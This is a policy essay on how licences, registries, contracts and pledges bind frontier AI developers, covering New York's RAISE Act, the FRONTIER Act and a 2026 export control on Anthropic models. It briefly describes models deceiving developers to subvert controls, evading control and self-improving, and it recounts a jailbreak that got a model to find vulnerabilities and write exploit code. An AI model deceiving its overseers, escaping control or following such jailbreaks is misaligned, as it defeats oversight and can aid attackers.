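# Licences, registries and contracts: how institutions bind frontier AI developers

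## When is an AI developer bound by a rule, and not merely by its word?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (Deschamps Marquis, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples of these models. Since 2023 governments have asked these companies to promise to test their models, guard them against theft and tell the public about the dangers, and the companies have mostly agreed. A company may keep such a promise for years and then stop, perhaps because a competitor is catching up. Unless an institution can act when that happens, the promise only describes what the company expects to do and does not bind it.

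The most convenient definitions come from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's bill text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data so that it can do many different tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to, so a company can qualify before it has anything to sell. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue first passes that mark in 2027 therefore becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028. California's law uses the same two thresholds,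 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

Most of the promises and rules concern the developer's safety framework, a document it writes for itself to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. In the New York act, "catastrophic" refers to a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Each developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework, so two companies can both comply with frameworks of very different strictness.

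### What an enforceable obligation needs

An enforceable obligation has five parts: an identified party that owes it, a duty definite enough to break, a way to detect a breach, someone entitled to act on the breach, and a consequence when they do. Calling something an obligation does not make it enforceable. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), for example, refers to a "profound obligation to behave responsibly" and, in the next paragraph, to "voluntary commitments".

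An obligation fails when one part is missing. "The industry will test its models" doesn't identify who is bound. "We will develop AI responsibly" does, but it would be hard to describe the conduct that breaks it. A company could break a precise promise about what happens inside its laboratory every week without anyone outside finding out. Even a public breach changes little if nobody has the right to demand anything of the company, or if the penalty is so small that the company treats it as a fee.

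Licences, registries and contracts each supply some of these parts. A licence is official permission to do what the law otherwise forbids, granted on conditions and open to suspension or withdrawal. Its main strength is its consequence, since a company that breaks a condition may lose the right to continue the activity. A registry is an official list on which a party must enter itself and facts about itself. The official who keeps it does not judge whether the party's activity is safe, but the list identifies who owes the duty and records statements that can later be compared with what happened. A contract gives each party legal remedies if the other breaks it, but the only party it entitles to act against the developer is the one the developer chose to deal with. Calling a rule a licence, registry or contract guarantees little, since a licence on the condition that its holder "act responsibly"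 is as vague as the pledge.

### The same duty in four forms

Take one duty, to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and put it into each form in turn.

If a developer's promise to report incidents promptly is only a public pledge, it is a statement on the company's website, which the company can edit. The company knows whether it has kept the pledge. Outsiders learn of a breach only if the incident comes out some other way, through an employee, a victim or a reporter, and somebody then works out when the company first knew. They can then complain, publish the story or stop buying from the company.

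Now suppose a hospital group buys access to the model and writes the same sentence into the contract. The group learns of a breach when the notice arrives late, when it reads about the incident in the news, or when it inspects the developer's records, if the contract gives it that right. It can claim compensation for losses caused by the breach, and it can end the contract if the terms allow. Other hospitals normally get nothing from the clause. The two parties can also agree to drop it, and the public may never learn that it existed.

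The filing duty is the only version that a legislature has written. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by putting off its determination. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that this earlier notice does not replace the 72-hour report.

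The act also defines incidents narrowly. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and loss of control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. The only incident that does not require harm is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

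In New York, the reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can see from the dates that a report came late. The public cannot, because the reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, though from 2028 DIGIT will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year. The state's Attorney General can sue over violations and ask a court for up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that she set up a unit to lead enforcement in November 2026. The act gives private parties no right to sue.

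There is a gap here that the five parts bring out. The reporting duty falls on every frontier developer, but the act's civil penalty for failing to report reaches only large ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the two provisions in the same way. A smaller developer with a model above the computing threshold therefore owes a perfectly definite duty to an identified office, and the act attaches no fine to ignoring it. Other laws might, because the act leaves existing duties and remedies in place. (Large developers must also register with DIGIT, a separate duty from incident reporting.)

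Finally, a licence to release frontier models could include 72-hour reporting among its conditions. The regulator would learn of a late report in the same way DIGIT would, and might learn more if the licence let it inspect the company's records. The main difference is that the regulator could suspend the licence, making each further day of offering the model unlawful. For a company that depends on income from the model, this is a much greater threat than a $1 million fine.

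Under all four forms, a developer's failure to report an incident can go unnoticed. The developer sees the incident first and may be the only one to see it, so a heavier penalty does little to improve detection and gives the company more reason to keep quiet. New York has two partial answers. Members of the public may report incidents to DIGIT, and in September 2026 the Attorney General urged workers to come forward with information about dangerous activity at AI companies, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Both work only if someone outside the company's management knows what happened.

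### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments began with voluntary pledges. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as an interim step while the administration worked on regulation. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), work towards sharing information about risks, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate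 change and cancer.

The companies making the commitments were named, but their duties were much less clear. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so a company that stayed a step behind the leaders could sign it and have no duties under the commitments that mention particular models. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. The text named no monitor and no sanction, as the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The White House itself called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

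A voluntary commitment can go unmet even when the failure is easy to detect. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeats a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give that access by late April 2024. The institute could easily tell, since it was the one waiting for access, but the agreement gave it no legal right to that access.

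The next month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These commitments asked more of companies. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The only part that any outsider could check was whether a company published its framework on time. The company itself sets the thresholds (with "input from trusted actors"), judges whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach later if it explains the change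 publicly.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether each of the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments had kept its word. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

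The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which is the indicator closest to incident reporting. Security for model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, which the paper gives as both 17% and 23%. Palantir appears to account for the difference, because the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks.

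The 53% figure is not the share of promises kept, because scores can be too low or too high. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Some may have protected their model weights well but had good reasons to say little about it. By contrast, the average score for marking AI-generated content was inflated to 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies also do this to sell their models. The researchers suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments fit how they already did business, in which case the pledge described their existing conduct more than it changed it.

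The study is therefore weak evidence about compliance, but much better evidence about how well careful outsiders could check the pledges. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, nearly a quarter, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. One indicator was whether the company protects children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though it encrypts messages end to end, which the researchers say prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children in them. A scorer could have withheld the point with equal justification.

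Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and fit each company's role in the industry, and that companies report publicly on what they did, for example six months after signing. Those changes would make the duty clearer and a breach easier to detect, but they would still leave nobody entitled to act on one. New York's legislature went further, concluding in the opening findings of the RAISE Act that disclosure had to be mandatory. It acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information.

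## How would a licence to build or release frontier AI work?

A licence would require a developer to persuade an official before it starts, whereas under a voluntary pledge outsiders judge the developer only after it has acted. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) gives the main reason for requiring a licence: advanced models might cause severe harm, and liability rules apply only after the harm has happened. No American statute yet requires such a licence, so the best guides to how one would work are the existing proposals and the industries that already have licences.

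### From the ban to the loss of the licence

If Congress made it unlawful to release a frontier model without a licence, the law would cover only conduct that met its definition of "release". A company that kept a powerful model to itself and used it to design the next one would not need a licence. Congress could instead require a licence for training. That would cover the company, but an official would have to decide whether to grant one before anyone knew what the model could do.

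The developer next submits an application. For a release licence, the application would contain the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a description of the safeguards, and evidence that the company protects the model's weights against theft. The official can grant the licence, refuse it or ask for more information.

The burden of proof matters a great deal because the tests are weak. Smith pointed out in January 2024 that even leading developers had discovered safety problems and new abilities after releasing their models. The evidence available to an official will therefore often be inconclusive. In those cases, the model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but can be released if the official must show that it is dangerous.

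A deadline can shift this burden implicitly. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework for AI that is weaker than the 1938 law. Under this framework, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate each model before release, but it cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement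 constrains developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity.

Smith proposes three kinds of licence conditions. Developers would train models in secure facilities, with controls on who can reach the weights and programmes to catch disloyal insiders. They would test each model at intervals during training, before release and afterwards. Once the model was in use, they would monitor what people ask of it and what it produces. The regulator can also require developers to let inspectors read their logs and question their staff, even if no incident has been reported.

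If a licence has no end date, the regulator must show that something has changed before revoking it. If it expires, the holder has to make the case for it again with current evidence. Renewal is more complicated for frontier models because developers keep changing them after release. The rules therefore have to specify which changes require a new decision. Otherwise, a developer could get a modest model approved and then add dangerous abilities through updates.

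Suspending a licence stops the activity during an investigation, while revoking it ends the permission. Both can work on a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. Neither can recall a model once the developer has published its weights, since anyone may already have downloaded and modified it. A regulator can therefore control an open-weight model effectively only by deciding whether to allow its release.

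### What should need the licence?

When a regulator licenses a company, it judges whether the organisation is fit to do this work. One decision covers many models, and the regulator can threaten to withdraw the licence for the entire business. However, it may hesitate to carry out that threat when the fault lies in one model and millions of people depend on the others.

A licence for each training run allows a narrower response and covers dangers that arise before release. In Smith's example, a developer trains a model in a poorly secured data centre, and a rival country steals the model. A release licence would come too late to prevent this, but it lets the regulator examine a finished model instead of a plan. In Smith's illustration of how the stages combine, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model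 to customers.

Regulators could also build licensing into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a scheme called "offline licensing", in which a chip performs a set amount of computing and then stops until its owner loads a new, digitally signed key. The regulator could enforce a refusal without finding an offender or going to court, because the chip would not run without a new key. But the mechanism does not distinguish dangerous training runs from harmless ones, so someone still has to decide who gets the keys. Chips sold without the mechanism would keep working, and a thief who obtained the signing key could license anyone.

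Finally, government could license private inspectors and let them examine developers. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took this approach. The original bill would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers that applied voluntarily. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage that its models had caused. This would give developers a reason to seek inspection, but people harmed by a certified developer's models would lose some of their ability to sue.

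### The FRONTIER Act

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing regime for advanced models under an independent oversight body. Their proposal was only an outline and never became law. The main federal bill of 2026, H.R. 9925, is far more detailed but would require less. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor was Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts.

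The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses New York's threshold of 10^26 computing operations but sorts companies differently. It defines "large" developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, and raises those figures to $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" ones. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This amounts to a registration duty because nobody judges the model, although it reads like a licence. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is modest for a company of this size.

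The bill's real licences go to the inspectors, which it calls independent verification organisations. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests, methods and staff qualifications to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the organisation departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. The organisation also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer failed to act on its advice.

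Each very large developer would have to hire one of these organisations and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the organisation would report on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill includes no method for weighing, for example, better medicine against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

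If the inspector finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The inspector then gives the government an opinion on whether this is enough. The developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill sets no penalty for inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, the developer may keep offering the model unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes.

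When a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can issue an emergency order to stop its development, release or internal use. An inspector who finds such a risk must refer the matter within 72 hours. The order can apply to any frontier developer, whatever its size. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, even without a technical assessment. The developer has 10 days after being served to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses no later than 45 days after it is served, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator can go to prison for up to ten years.

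The trigger is broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model presents such a risk today, even though the harm may be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant.

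Even on the broad reading, a developer can proceed until the Secretary acts. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, whereas an applicant for a licence would have to show that its model was safe. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Improvised measures such as the export controls and release requests of June 2026 would need a different justification.

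### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an early outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control of the industry's pace. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

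The second principle comes closest to a licence. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a passage in which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could then block commercial releases, and also internal training and use, if these posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". An official could therefore act on a danger that was serious but not imminent. The wording fits both a system in which every release needs approval and one in which a release goes ahead unless the government objects, so it leaves open whether a developer could release a model when the tests are inconclusive.

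Under the fourth principle, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The fifth would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap between 14 days and 60 shows why a company might want a law, because a long wait hurts Anthropic much less if its competitors have to wait too.

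Some critics want an outright ban, with no option of a licence. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles but doubts that the tests and audits would constrain companies, because Amodei does not explain what would make a company take them seriously.

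### State law and the new Congress

A federal law could also remove state rules that already bind developers. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The second area expressly includes any requirement to obtain approval before training or releasing a model, where it concerns catastrophic risk. States could therefore not set up their own licensing regimes for catastrophic risk, and the bill doesn't create a federal one. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

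Companies argue that they need one set of rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a panel on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules weigh most on small firms. The small-firm argument is weaker for frontier rules than for AI law in general, since few small firms train models above 10^26 operations. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The freeze was part of an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered. H.R. 9925 as introduced has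 no such time limit, so its narrower preemption would last until Congress changed it.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes section 9 to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, and says that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

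A floor requires somebody to decide which law protects more, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. This could be hard with New York's act, which allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal bill allows $1 million for each day a violation continues. Unlike New York's act, the federal bill requires a report when someone steals a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, and extends its penalties for failing to report to smaller frontier developers. A court that compared the laws clause by clause could keep different parts of each.

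The FRONTIER Act has not become law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under different leadership, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

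These majorities let Democrats decide which bills get hearings and votes, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said that AI would be a top priority. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the party has. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 representatives and 11 senators would have to join the Democrats counted so far. The elections have made a stronger bill more likely to reach a vote, but any licensing law still needs support from either many Republicans or the President.

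### What drugs and aircraft show

FDA drug approval is the usual model for a release licence. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown through trials that the drug is safe and effective. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a report by the trade association BIO and its partners, found that 7.9% of drug programmes that entered the first stage of human trials won approval, and that the process took 10.5 years on average. Of those that reached the FDA as finished applications, 90.6% won approval.

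The FDA turns down few of the drugs submitted for approval because most drop out earlier, some for commercial reasons but many because the trials required by law show that they don't work or aren't safe. Much of the approval requirement's effect comes from the evidence that companies must produce before they apply. A licence for AI would need tests of similar quality, or officials would have to choose among applications that hadn't been filtered.

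In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that "approval regulation", in which a government grants a licence based on required experiments, is a weak fit for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. The risks may spread from one place to another, and many different actors take part in building and using a model. A drug, by contrast, has a fixed formula, and a trial mainly endangers the people who agreed to take part. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation could still be used later, as testing improves and governments learn from other kinds of AI rules.

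Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example to follow, and that Anthropic proposed that an agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models. But the FAA authorises some of the aircraft manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

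The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew of the result and did not pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure.

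The FAA also held back from using its own power. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. A Commerce Secretary deciding whether to sign an emergency order would face the same temptation to wait, because a large company would be promising a repair and no disaster would yet have happened to justify the cost of stopping.

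Inspectors under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees, since they could not be on the developer's staff. The government could also order a fresh assessment to check their findings. Still, each developer would choose and hire its own inspector, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories. An inspector that lost one client over a harsh report might lose a fifth of its market. The institute suggests that a government team could be faster, with so few companies to examine.

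### Objections to licensing

Critics worry that a licence protects the companies that already have one. Smith accepts that complex rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over billions in revenue. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for very large developers, which must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money in three years and sold little would therefore not need an inspector, however powerful its model. A threshold based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory and still spare small firms.

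Any threshold in computing operations will also go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider such advances when reviewing the thresholds, but allows only increases. If a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations in 2028, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to it. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 starts at 10^25 operations, calls for a review at least once a year and would eventually replace computing thresholds with ones based on capability, according to The Decoder. Capability is the better measure of danger, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether a law based on capability covers it. A computing threshold could still be useful for deciding which developers must run that test.

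The shortage of expertise is harder to answer. Smith observed that companies and universities have the knowledge of machine learning that the federal government lacks. A regulator can make up for some of this by requiring the developer to prove its case, since finding flaws in an argument is easier than constructing it, but the regulator still needs people who can recognise those flaws. Private inspectors could do this work, but the government must then know enough to judge the inspectors. The 737 MAX is a warning, although the FAA's failure was partly one of will, since it kept the aircraft in service even though its own analysts had produced an alarming estimate.

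A licence might also violate the US Constitution. Under the First Amendment, courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that let officials forbid speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to decide promptly. Whether these rules apply to AI depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. Developers can point to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government can reply that it regulates what a model does, such as helping someone make a weapon, and not the ideas it expresses. That reply is stronger for a licence tied to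 specific dangerous capabilities than for one that lets an official refuse any model that seems harmful.

The FRONTIER Act would be open to challenge on this point if a court treated a model as speech. A provisional order could stop a release for up to 45 days, and during that time no court could consider whether the evidence supported the order. The developer could argue only that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

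Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, is a smaller obstacle. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize food it considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act gives developers more protection than that. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and may skip this step only by explaining in writing why the danger cannot wait. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order. The public is told less, because the Secretary must publish final orders, but a provisional order that lapses goes only to the developer and to committees of Congress.

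## Is the United States already licensing frontier models without a licensing law?

From 12 to 30 June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before it could let foreign nationals use its newest public model. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI, so the department used its power over exports. In the same month, OpenAI held back a new model at the administration's request, although no known legal order required it to. These two cases are the main evidence for de facto licensing, in which developers wait for official consent before releasing models even though no statute requires a licence.

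### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the export control, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could use. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

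The government has access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves.

Section 3 also contains a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but the disclaimer does not stop them from using another law, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the later export control a "stark contradiction" of the order. The control was probably consistent with the order's text, although it contradicted its message.

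### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Using the jailbreak, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

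Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and accounts of the calls differ. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls claimed that the company dismissed the government's concerns. Several sources added that officials had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new order. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything.

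A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required the company, "until further notice", to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere (NewsTimes, 2026). Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer.

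Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for a list of approved organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

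Anthropic announced four commitments along with Fable's return. It would give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Anthropic had already promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Lutnick's letter of 26 June. These promises resemble licence conditions. It is unclear whether Lutnick demanded them, but he had kept the power to bring the controls back.

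### How an export control reaches users at home

Exporters normally find out from published rules whether a product needs a licence. The Commerce Department can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that particular transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department does not publish these letters and has often used them to restrict semiconductor sales to China.

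*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

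The control reached Americans using a chatbot at home through the "deemed export" rule, although neither ground mentions them. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so any conversation might have been an illegal export. A wilful violation of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not do so without risking serving foreign nationals too. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality might have kept its domestic service running, so the same measure could have less effect at home next time.

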